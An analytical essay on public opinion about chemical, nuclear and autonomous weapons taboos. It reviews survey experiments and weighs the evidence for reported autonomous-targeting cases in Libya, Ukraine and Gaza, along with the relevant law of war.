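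Some evidence suggests that officials pay attention to public opinion. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites an experiment in which British politicians changed their views on international issues after seeing polling data, and another in which public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. Richard Nixon also feared an uproar over nuclear use in Vietnam. But public opinion can restrain a government only if people find out what it has done, and a government that doesn't face elections has less to fear from the public.

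Surveys of the public may also be a rough guide to how leaders think. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) cites Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 pairs of experiments, each run on both political elites and ordinary people. In more than 98% of the pairs, both groups' answers moved in the same direction. The two groups could still differ greatly in the share who would support a given attack.

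### How researchers test opinions, including hidden ones

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story, for example one in which an air strike kills 100 civilians and one in which it kills 1,000. Because the groups are random, any difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the stories.

People may not answer honestly if they expect others to disapprove. A list experiment gets around this. Suppose researchers show half the respondents four policies and ask how many they support, but not which ones. The other half see the same four policies plus a fifth, the use of chemical weapons. If the first group supports 2.0 policies on average and the second supports 2.3, about 30% of people support using chemical weapons. If only 15% say so when asked directly, about another 15% are hiding their support.

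List experiments protect respondents but give imprecise results. With 500 people in each group, and answers that typically vary by about one policy, the margin of error is around 12 percentage points. A single experiment of this size therefore can't establish that 10% of people are hiding their views.

In *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022) ran three list experiments and concluded that between 10% and 17% of Americans misstate their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly. Some people who appear to support the taboo privately reject it, so ordinary polls overstate its strength. But people hide an opinion only if they expect it to embarrass them, so the same result is evidence that the stigma works. The stigma could still weaken if these people learned how many others agreed with them and began to speak up.

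According to Schwartz, the same research found no sign that people hide support for using nuclear weapons. Americans apparently find it less embarrassing to endorse a nuclear strike than a gas attack.

### Would people accept a nuclear strike?

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked Americans about attacking a terrorist laboratory that was building an atomic bomb. Support for using a nuclear weapon rose sharply when it was more likely than a conventional one to destroy the target. People who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies. Gibbons and Lieber warned that a first violation could remove this kind of strategic restraint.

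Schwartz adapted this experiment in 2021 to see whether people judge a nuclear attack differently when another country carries it out. About 800 Americans read that a nuclear strike had destroyed an atomic weapons laboratory belonging to the Islamic State and had unintentionally killed 1,000 civilians. The experiment randomly varied whether the attacker was the United States, France, Russia or Pakistan.

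Approval was 53.8% for an American strike and 54.3% for a French one. Compared with the American strike, approval was 14 points lower for a Russian strike and 10 points lower for a Pakistani one. Schwartz had predicted that people would be less tolerant of a strike by an ally than of one by their own country, but they were not. In a separate experiment with about 900 Americans, approval of a nuclear attack intended to kill 100,000 Iranian civilians was no lower when Israel launched it than when the United States did.

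A further experiment suggests that Russia's lower rating reflects Americans' attitudes toward Russia rather than a taboo against nuclear weapons. Schwartz varied both the attacker and the weapon, and found that Americans approved less of a strike by Russia than of one by their own country even when the strike was conventional.

If real opinion resembles these survey results, a nuclear-armed government could expect little punishment from the public in friendly countries, at least after attacking a hated enemy. Roughly 40% of Americans approved even of the Russian strike.

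These scenarios were favourable to nuclear use because the targets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons and the strike achieved something most Americans wanted. Schwartz replies that a norm's strength shows only when breaking it would bring some benefit, and gives the example of American support for the ban on torture, which seemed solid until the attacks of September 2001. That is a good reason to include hard cases, but not to treat the percentages as a general measure of support for nuclear war.

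### Does the type of weapon matter by itself?

Allison and colleagues surveyed attitudes to six types of weapon in a single study. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States might strike a munitions factory. Each person compared ten pairs of possible strikes. The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the target country, the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount").

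The table gives the effect of each feature on approval, measured on a five-point scale, with the other features held constant.

| Change in the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon instead of conventional | Up 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance |
| Cluster munition instead of conventional | Down 0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | Down 0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | Down 0.76 |
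| Nuclear instead of conventional | Down 0.91 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | Down 0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | Down 0.57 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | Up 0.18 |

Given a choice between a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65% chance, 76% of respondents chose the non-nuclear strike. This contrasts with the 2013 experiment, perhaps because these respondents had several alternatives to nuclear weapons and faced an enemy that could retaliate with its own.

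Allison and colleagues call casualties the main influence on support. Casualties were very important to 71.4% of respondents, compared with 57.6% for the type of weapon. But people may underestimate how much the type of weapon influences them. Replacing a conventional weapon with a chemical, biological or nuclear one reduced approval more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount".

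Fear of a counterattack doesn't seem to explain the ranking. About 87% of respondents expected a significant Chinese counterattack after a conventional strike, and nearly the same share expected one after a chemical strike. However, the researchers did not ask how bad the counterattack would be. The experiment also held the description of the harm constant, but respondents may still have imagined different harms. They may have pictured more deaths when they read "a massive amount" next to "nuclear" than next to "conventional", and they may have been thinking of radiation or disease that would outlast the attack.

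Fewer than a third of respondents strongly supported banning cluster munitions, while more than two-thirds strongly supported bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The stigma against cluster munitions is fairly weak among ordinary people in the United States, which fits the country's history of staying out of the treaty that bans them.

### What happens after people see a norm challenged or broken

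Most of this research measures whether people would accept a violation. To tell whether violations weaken or strengthen a taboo, researchers would need to know whether a violation changes what people think of the rule afterwards, and very few have tested that.

The closest test used an American presidential candidate's real attacks on nuclear norms. In *The Trump Taboo Test*, Gelpi and Assaf surveyed 1,567 American adults in the week before the 2016 election, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Each person read one of three news stories based on statements by Donald Trump, in which he criticised the nuclear agreement with Iran (an ordinary Republican position), supported Japan acquiring nuclear weapons, or entertained using a nuclear weapon against the Islamic State. Half the participants read versions that attributed the statements to a fictional Republican called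 Paul Evans.

Responses varied with the subject of the story but not significantly with the speaker's identity. Among Republicans, 78% of those who read the criticism of the Iran agreement said the agreement made the world less safe, compared with about 60% of those who read the other stories. The call for a nuclear strike on the Islamic State did not similarly raise support for using nuclear weapons. About 32% of Republicans who read it supported using nuclear weapons first, compared with 40% of those who read about Iran. When the question was specifically about the Islamic State, the figures were 43% and 44%.

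In one sign of erosion, 57% of Republicans who read the case for a Japanese bomb called preventing the spread of nuclear weapons "very important", compared with 77% of those who read about Iran. Reading the Japanese case did not make them more likely to oppose the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they still accepted the rule but cared less about it. When people care less about a norm, fewer of them will probably defend it if someone breaks it.

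Gelpi and Assaf interpret their results as evidence of strong norms, which is plausible but somewhat overstated. Only about 170 people from each party read each story, so the experiment could have missed a change of several points. Many participants had presumably already heard Trump's views during the campaign. A politician who talks about using a nuclear weapon also challenges the norm's validity, which may affect people very differently from an actual explosion.

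*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) draws on a declassified 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. Up to 91% supported using chemical weapons against Japan, but only 24% wanted to use them first, while 67% favoured using them only in retaliation. Some soldiers had breathed tear gas, a mild form of the weapon, in a new kind of training, and this reduced their support for using chemical weapons.

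That finding supports the view that violations strengthen taboos, since unpleasant experience of a weapon seems to have made soldiers more reluctant to use it. But exposure to tear gas in a training camp is neither a violation nor a lethal attack, and soldiers whose friends had died from Japanese gas might have wanted revenge instead.

In other experiments, Schwartz told people about a nuclear strike that had already happened, and Morse and Pratt told people about invasions and arrests. Both studies measured how respondents judged the act or its perpetrator, but neither reported whether respondents became more willing to let their own country do the same.

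A direct test would give one group a report of a violation that went unpunished, a second group the same report but with severe punishment, and a third group no report. Researchers would then ask everyone about the rule and about their own country's use of the weapon, and preferably ask again some weeks later. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point change. That is affordable for a large survey, so the method's limits do not explain the shortage of such tests.

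### Can the surveys themselves weaken the norm?

Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020), in *Breaking Bad?*, argue that surveys like these can do harm. They found that asking Americans their preferences about war crimes worsened their understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations in war. A question that offers an illegal attack as one of two options may imply that governments are free to choose it. The researchers also found that telling people the results of earlier surveys could increase support for war crimes.

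The second result is also some of the best evidence in this research for erosion. People who learned that many others would accept a war crime became more willing to accept one themselves, much as the dice players described earlier lied more after learning about other people's lies. However, the survey respondents learned about other people's opinions, not about a violation.

Schwartz defends survey experiments by citing research in which telling participants more about the researchers' aims did not significantly change the results. This answers the charge that respondents say what they think the researchers want to hear, but not the charge that they learn something false about the law from the question itself. Changing the options was a better response. Carpenter and Montgomery had complained that an earlier version of the Iran scenario allowed only a nuclear strike or a costly ground war,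 so Schwartz also asked respondents to choose between a nuclear strike and withdrawing all the troops.

### What people think of autonomous weapons

For years, campaigners have cited polls showing that most people oppose autonomous weapons. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that in a poll of 20,505 adults in 28 countries, an average of 61% opposed using them, 21% supported it and 17% had no opinion. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that of those opposed, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable, and 42% that they might fail technically. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned the poll.

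In February 2026, 79% of Americans told Morning Consult (*Flash Survey*, 2026) that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. Another 2026 survey asked about a specific system and found much weaker resistance.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from studying satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

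The autonomous defence system came last in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. In the other eight countries, people leaned slightly towards accepting it.

Differences in the questions probably explain most of the gap between these surveys. When nothing is at stake, it is easy to agree that a human should always decide, but a defence system that destroys enemy units has an obvious benefit. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed to attack might have met more resistance. A question about "enemy units" also leaves out civilians, whom the system might hit by mistake.

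### Does opposition survive better accuracy or use by an enemy?

Michael Horowitz ran an early experiment on public support for autonomous weapons in the United States in 2015. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 41% supported the weapons when they were described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, but 61% supported them when they were described as protecting American soldiers and working better.

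Charli Carpenter objected that Horowitz's experiment had led people to think only about military benefits. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Carpenter argued that Horowitz had measured when people will set aside their moral concerns, not what those concerns are. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that opposition depends on context and that varying the context is a standard way to study it. Both points are reasonable. The experiment can't show how many people object morally to these weapons, but governments will advertise the weapons' military benefits, so it matters how people respond to them.

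Later experiments support Horowitz on accuracy. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, found that Americans' attitudes depended mainly on whether they thought autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons operated by people. Concern for victims' dignity mattered less, and telling respondents that a commander could be held responsible did not make them more favourable. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a later experiment by the same researchers and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries, although overall support was higher in China.

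Some people would still oppose the weapons even if they became more accurate. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two American surveys and found that moral conviction was common, but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. In the nine-country survey, people who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less favourable to the autonomous defence system, but respondents' general views on whether AI benefits society predicted their support far more strongly.

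Opposition to autonomous weapons looks less like a taboo than opposition to nuclear weapons does. In the experiment by Allison and colleagues, raising the chance of success from 65% to 95% increased approval of a nuclear strike only about half as much as it increased approval of a conventional one. Better performance seems to win over many opponents of autonomous weapons. The 75% of Americans who told Morning Consult that AI is "not yet reliable enough" for such decisions without human oversight might change their minds if it became reliable enough.

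There is less evidence on how the enemy affects support. Horowitz's respondents were more supportive if other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons. In the four-country experiment, whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more in favour of its military use, perhaps because they feared falling behind a rival, but a single survey can't establish the reason.

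An enemy also provokes people less by developing a weapon than by using it. The soldiers in Hawaii were far more willing to use gas in retaliation than to use it first. If people feel the same way about autonomous weapons, most voters could oppose using them first but support using them after an enemy does.

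## Autonomous targeting in war: what has been used and what rule it might break

An enemy's use of autonomous weapons can sway voters only if they believe it happened. Journalists have several times reported a first killing by such a weapon, most prominently in Libya in 2021 and in Ukraine in 2026. Each case is less certain than the headlines implied. It is also doubtful that any of these killings was the first, because some weapons have selected their own targets within narrow limits for more than forty years.

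### Older weapons with narrow limits

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on warships since 1980, shoots at missiles that may be only seconds away. In automatic mode, its computer tracks approaching objects, picks out those whose speed and course look threatening, and fires without waiting for approval. The crew decides when to switch this mode on and can stop the gun, but the Phalanx is still an autonomous weapon system in the full sense. Navies discuss it openly, and few people object to it because its usual targets are missiles over open sea.

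Such systems still make mistakes. In 1991 a Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and some rounds hit the battleship. The Patriot, an American air defence missile, also has an automatic mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In the British case the computer classified the aircraft as a hostile missile and the crew approved the shot. In the American case, by most accounts, the battery was in automatic mode and launched as soon as the crew made its launchers ready. If so, a weapon selected a target and killed a person without anyone approving that specific shot 17 years before the events in Libya, though everyone involved regarded the death as an accident.

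Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, leave more of the decision to software. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article from The Verge about the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s. Troops launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It can stay there for up to nine hours, searching for radar signals, and it dives onto any radar it detects without anyone approving that particular target. The attack may kill soldiers operating the radar, but civilians are unlikely to be carrying one.

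Some artillery shells work similarly over a much smaller area. The German SMArt 155, which Ukraine has fired at Russian armour, releases two submunitions that scan the ground beneath them and attack a vehicle if they detect one. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts such weapons partly because of this ability, so governments at the time treated automatic target selection as a safeguard for civilians.

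According to a 2021 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which Rešlová reprints, armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, in places without civilians and under close supervision. The more recent cases are controversial because they seem to lack some of these limits.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The reports about Libya came from a short passage in a 548-page document by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. The Panel described how Turkish weapons and advisers had helped the government in Tripoli drive back the forces of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar, in 2020. It wrote that convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It said the autonomous weapons "were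 programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. Its Turkish manufacturer, STM, has advertised software that lets the drone attack vehicles and people.

The Panel's wording doesn't show whether any weapon attacked autonomously. The "or" means remotely piloted drones may have carried out any given attack. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do without a data link, but doesn't establish that the link was off when they attacked. The passage also gives no date, place or victim for an autonomous strike. Press reports usually dated the incident to March 2020, but that is only when the government in Tripoli announced its offensive.

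The Panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The Verge took "significant casualties" in the report's next paragraph to mean Haftar's troops, but the sentence is about losses of Pantsir air defence systems. Axios noted in *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died, though it thought the experts implied that some had. Haftar's enemies were also using howitzers and rockets in the same offensive, so finding a dead soldier would not have shown which weapon killed him.

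The Panel based this part of its report on confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published analyses, social media commentary and its own analysis. This evidence may be enough to show that Turkish technology changed the course of the war, which was the Panel's point, but it is weak support for a claim about how a drone's software behaved.

Specialists read these lines differently. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, thought they "heavily" implied that the drones had used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said that nobody knew whether it had. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) kept the claim conditional, and Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* calls the episode a "possible use". By contrast, Stop Killer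 Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* treated it as an established fact. Campaigners had good reason to want a first case, since documented victims had given the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions much of their force, but the Libya episode did not provide a documented case.

Turkey and STM could have settled the matter but did not. The Panel complained that Turkey had given no reply, or no detailed one, to its questions about arms supplies. STM's chief executive told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button, but this is hard to reconcile with some of the company's advertising.

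### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Radio jamming has pushed both armies in Ukraine towards autonomy. A pilot flying a small attack drone often loses the video signal in the last few hundred metres, as the drone comes within range of the enemy's jammers. Engineers responded with terminal guidance. The pilot locks onto a target on the screen, such as a truck, and the software follows its image and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails.

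A person has chosen the truck, so this is not autonomous targeting. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates Russia's use of machine vision to the Lancet-3 loitering munition in the second half of 2023. It concluded in 2025 that drones of this type still could not tell targets apart by themselves. By January 2026 the technology was common enough that Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) described Ukrainian units using drones that finish an attack without an operator.

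Ukraine has applied the same method to air defence. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, described interceptors used against Russia's Shahed attack drones. According to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, the operator selects a Shahed on the screen and gives the command, and the interceptor then flies to it and recognises it unaided. dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026) quotes him as saying that the next step is "when cheap drones will search for targets and destroy them".

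Terminal guidance is a small step from autonomous targeting. Software that can recognise a truck well enough to follow it can, with more training, look for trucks on its own. The camera, computer and explosive stay the same, but the program no longer waits for a person to mark the target.

### Claims by Ukrainian drone makers

Some Ukrainian companies say their drones have already worked without that mark. In October 2023 the manufacturer Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drones had attacked Russian targets autonomously on a small scale. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and supplies technology to the Ukrainian army, made a more detailed claim to the same magazine about a test two years earlier.

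Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024. Ten quadcopters flew to the front in what their makers called "Terminator mode", cut their communications link, searched for targets and attacked what they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the drones were instructed to destroy everything they encountered.

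If the account is true, this is a clearer example of autonomous targeting than anything in Libya, because people chose only the area and left the software to select the targets. But nobody watched the attack as it happened; the Ukrainians sent piloted drones over the area afterwards and concluded from the recordings that the ten quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Because the front was under constant shelling, another weapon could have killed a soldier whose body was found later.

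The claim also has only one source, a man who sells drones and was speaking at a press event at a Ukrainian embassy. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and, according to Small Wars Journal, is unlikely to, because its official position is that it fields no systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. The journal even describes Ukraine as prohibiting AI in the final stage of an interception. That is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's account of the interceptors, so official descriptions of policy are evidently a poor guide to what Ukrainian drones do.

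### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented recent case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Around six small winged drones called Molniyas approached a petrol station. One exploded nearby and killed three civilians, whom The Insider names as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

In August the New York Times published the findings of Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They believe that Russian operators programmed the drones to fly to the petrol station and that software picked the final target there. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none transmitted radio signals. Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a computer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars,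 in the wreckage of such drones. Its unencrypted data included pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks.

Ukraine recovered several Molniyas that had failed to explode, and the newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two of them, so Russia was likely testing drones that choose their final targets. But the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) attributes the readable data to drones that had not exploded. The conclusion about the fatal drone therefore depends at least partly on its resemblance to the others.

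The Nvidia computer alone proves little. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called it the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI, but Nvidia points out that the module has many uses, and Ukrainian intelligence found the same one in a new Russian cruise missile. The code is stronger evidence, because a drone that only flies to stored coordinates would not need code for recognising a propane tank.

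Even if the Ukrainian account is right in every detail, the software did not select the people who died. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building on its way to the target. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia "without a human in the loop". That description is defensible for the drone's last moments, but people had chosen to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, and bystanders could easily have died even if a pilot had been steering.

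Meduza, Tu.no and The Insider quote no Russian response to the findings. Ukraine is doing something similar. Fedorov, who had left office by then, said that Ukrainian forces were testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea. He evidently did not expect the admission to embarrass his country. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

### Target recommendation in Gaza and the Iran war

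The most widely discussed military uses of AI have been systems that recommend targets. In November 2023, early in Israel's war in Gaza, the Israeli military publicised a system called the Gospel, which helps it find buildings to bomb. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, described another called Lavender, which scored individual Palestinians on how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

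According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. They said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, often checking only that the person was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must verify every target independently.

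At 20 seconds each, one officer working eight hours a day could approve all 37,000 names in less than a month. A review that short can hardly correct many mistakes. Still, a person made each decision, and air crews then attacked the chosen man or building, so neither system was an autonomous weapon. The evidence also differs from that in Ukraine. Israel admits using the software, and the dispute is over how much its officers relied on it, a question that depends on anonymous testimony. The strikes killed very many people, but nobody outside the military can say how many of them the software had proposed.

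The United States describes its practice in similar terms. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its suggestions. Small Wars Journal reports that AI-assisted targeting was also used in the 2026 war with Iran. It explains that American procedures allow software to help detect, identify or rank targets, while a person keeps the authority to attack. These procedures describe how the system is meant to work, and do not establish how carefully officers examined any particular target.

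Public debate often merges these systems with autonomous weapons, partly because newspapers call both "AI weapons" and both raise the fear that a computer's error will kill someone. Critics also make the serious argument that an officer who approves everything the software recommends has in effect handed it the decision. But the remedies differ. A rule requiring a person to approve every target would forbid the Terminator test but still allow Lavender. A rule about how long officers must spend on each target, or what they must check, would have most effect on systems like Lavender.

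McDonald observes that some people class all loitering munitions as lethal autonomous weapons and others do not, because the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has moved over the decades. On the broadest definition, even a landmine qualifies, since it attacks whoever steps on it. Two people can therefore agree about all the facts even if one says that autonomous weapons have been killing people for a century and the other says that they may never have killed anyone.

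### Why autonomy is hard to prove

Laboratories can find traces of sarin in soil and blood weeks after an attack, but samples from a wound can't show whether a person or a program chose the victim. As Kallenborn put it, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

Wreckage can help investigators judge whether a drone chose its own target. If a drone has no antenna, nobody was steering it by radio. But many drones in Ukraine are steered through a fibre-optic cable instead, so investigators must also look for a spool. A drone with neither may have been flying to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. Code for recognising objects makes autonomous selection more likely, though it shows only what the drone could have done. A drone with a working antenna may still have been operating alone, because its operator had switched modes or lost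 the signal.

Only a record of the flight can show what happened, such as a log of the objects the software detected and the one it attacked, or a recording of the operator's screen. The explosion usually destroys any record on board, and the attacker keeps any stored elsewhere. Small Wars Journal warns that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. The Zaporizhzhia investigators were lucky that several drones failed to explode and that their computers were not encrypted. Russia can easily encrypt the computers in future drones.

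Testimony is the other main source, and it can understate or overstate autonomy. Governments that expect criticism have reason to play it down, while companies have reason to exaggerate it to sell drones. An army that has just hit a civilian building might also prefer to blame the software. An admission of autonomous targeting may therefore be less credible than an admission of using gas, which is nearly always against the speaker's interest.

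For autonomous targeting, the chance of identification (p in the decision rule) depends on showing both who launched the weapon and that no person chose the target. Nobody doubts that Russia attacked Zaporizhzhia, but a government that wanted to punish Russia specifically for using autonomy would have to rely on the much weaker finding that no person chose the target.

### Is existing law enough?

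No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, so their legal limits come from the general law of war. Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to check the target and spare civilians. These rules already prohibit an army from launching a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians into a crowded street.

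People who think this law is sufficient focus on the person who launches the weapon. A commander who sends a Harpy towards enemy air defences knows what kind of object it will attack and roughly where. In their view, the launch is unlawful if that isn't enough to keep civilians safe, and otherwise they see no reason to object to the missing approval. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, set out related arguments in a 2013 report that Rešlová reprints. Supporters of the technology hold that robots need only be as good as the people they replace, "which is not always a very high standard". The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed building the legal rules into the software. If robots came to follow the law better than soldiers do, armies might have a duty to use them.

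The ICRC takes the opposite view, that states need new binding rules. It argues that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. This makes proportionality difficult to judge. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack military trucks on a road that has been empty of civilians all morning. By the time the drone finds a truck, a bus full of refugees has stopped beside it. The commander's judgement was sound at launch, but nobody could revise it when the bus arrived. The danger may be slight with a small drone that flies for half an hour, but it grows with the length of the flight and the size of the area the drone searches.

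Machine learning makes the effects even harder to predict. Kallenborn contrasts the Harpy, which reacts to radar, with software that might mistake a child for a soldier. He cites research in which changing a single pixel led an image classifier to a completely different answer. The law also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The fighters fleeing in Libya were lawful targets because retreating troops have not surrendered, but a drone programmed to destroy everything it encounters would need to recognise when someone is surrendering to comply with the law.

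A further difficulty, raised in Small Wars Journal, is whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state should be held responsible for a target that nobody selected. Existing law partly answers this, since a state is responsible for what its armed forces do with any weapon, and commanders remain responsible for the systems they use. The gap is mostly in criminal law, because war crimes generally require intent or at least knowledge, and a commander who reasonably trusted well-tested software may have had neither.

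The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the targets, area, duration and presence of civilians, and require supervision that allows someone to intervene. In 2021 it said these proposals were in line with how armies already used such weapons. Reports from Ukraine make that claim harder to defend. The Terminator test, if it happened, would have broken the proposed ban on attacking people, and the strike on Zaporizhzhia went against the proposed limits on targets and area.

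Supporters of existing law can fairly reply that it already covers the worst of these acts. The clearest breach in Libya was of the arms embargo. In Zaporizhzhia, the legal question begins with the people who chose a petrol station as the target and sent an experimental drone into a city. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it serves the military. The Terminator test would be unlawful if civilians might have been in the search area, and a few hundred were still living in Chasiv Yar at the time.

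But the law would judge each of these attacks the same way if a careless pilot had carried it out. It does not settle whether a person must approve a target when the weapon is accurate and no civilians are near. The disputed norm of human control mainly concerns that situation, so an autonomous strike on a lone tank in an empty field could violate the emerging norm without breaking any law in force.

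### The cases compared

| Case | Autonomy in choosing the target | Deaths | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx guns on warships | High, but mainly against incoming missiles | None intended | Strong, because navies describe the system openly |
| Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18, 2003 | High, by most accounts | One pilot, by mistake | Fairly strong, from military investigations |
| Harpy loitering munition | High, but only against radars | Possible among radar crews | Strong on the design, less so on particular strikes |
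| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Possible, not established | None established | Weak, with no date, place or victim |
| Saker Scout in Ukraine, 2023 | High, if the claim is true | Unknown | Weak, from the manufacturer |
| Terminal guidance in Ukraine, since 2023 | Low, because a person picks the target | Probably many | Strong, from widespread use by both armies |
| "Terminator" test near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Very high, if the claim is true | Reportedly two soldiers | Weak, from one interested source |
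| Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | High for the final target, but people chose the petrol station | Three civilians, apparently not the selected target | Moderate, with physical evidence from a party to the war |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | High, according to a former minister | None reported | Moderate, as an official admission without details |
| Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, since 2023 | Low, because people approved the targets, sometimes in seconds | Very many, but the software's share is unknown | Strong that Israel used them, moderate on how |
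| AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war, 2026 | Low, because a person authorises each attack | Unknown share | Limited, from general descriptions of procedure |

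## How routine military use sets a standard without a treaty

Navies have used automatic guns for more than forty years with hardly any protest, and that use may have done more to settle what governments accept than the reported strikes in Libya and Ukraine that made headlines. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that norms arise from what armed forces design, test, train for and do, as well as from public debate. If so, an early use can set a standard without anyone breaking or defending a rule.

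### How a procedure becomes a norm

Most studies of weapons taboos follow arguments between governments, campaigners and lawyers. Bode and Huelss object that these studies start too late. Scholars have examined how people came to condemn gas and nuclear weapons after armies had used them, but have paid less attention to how armies first came to see particular uses as appropriate.

Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms about what is right, such as sparing civilians, from procedural norms about what works inside an organisation, such as following the chain of command and defeating the enemy efficiently. Scholars usually assume that procedures put fundamental norms into effect, but Bode and Huelss think procedures can also change them.

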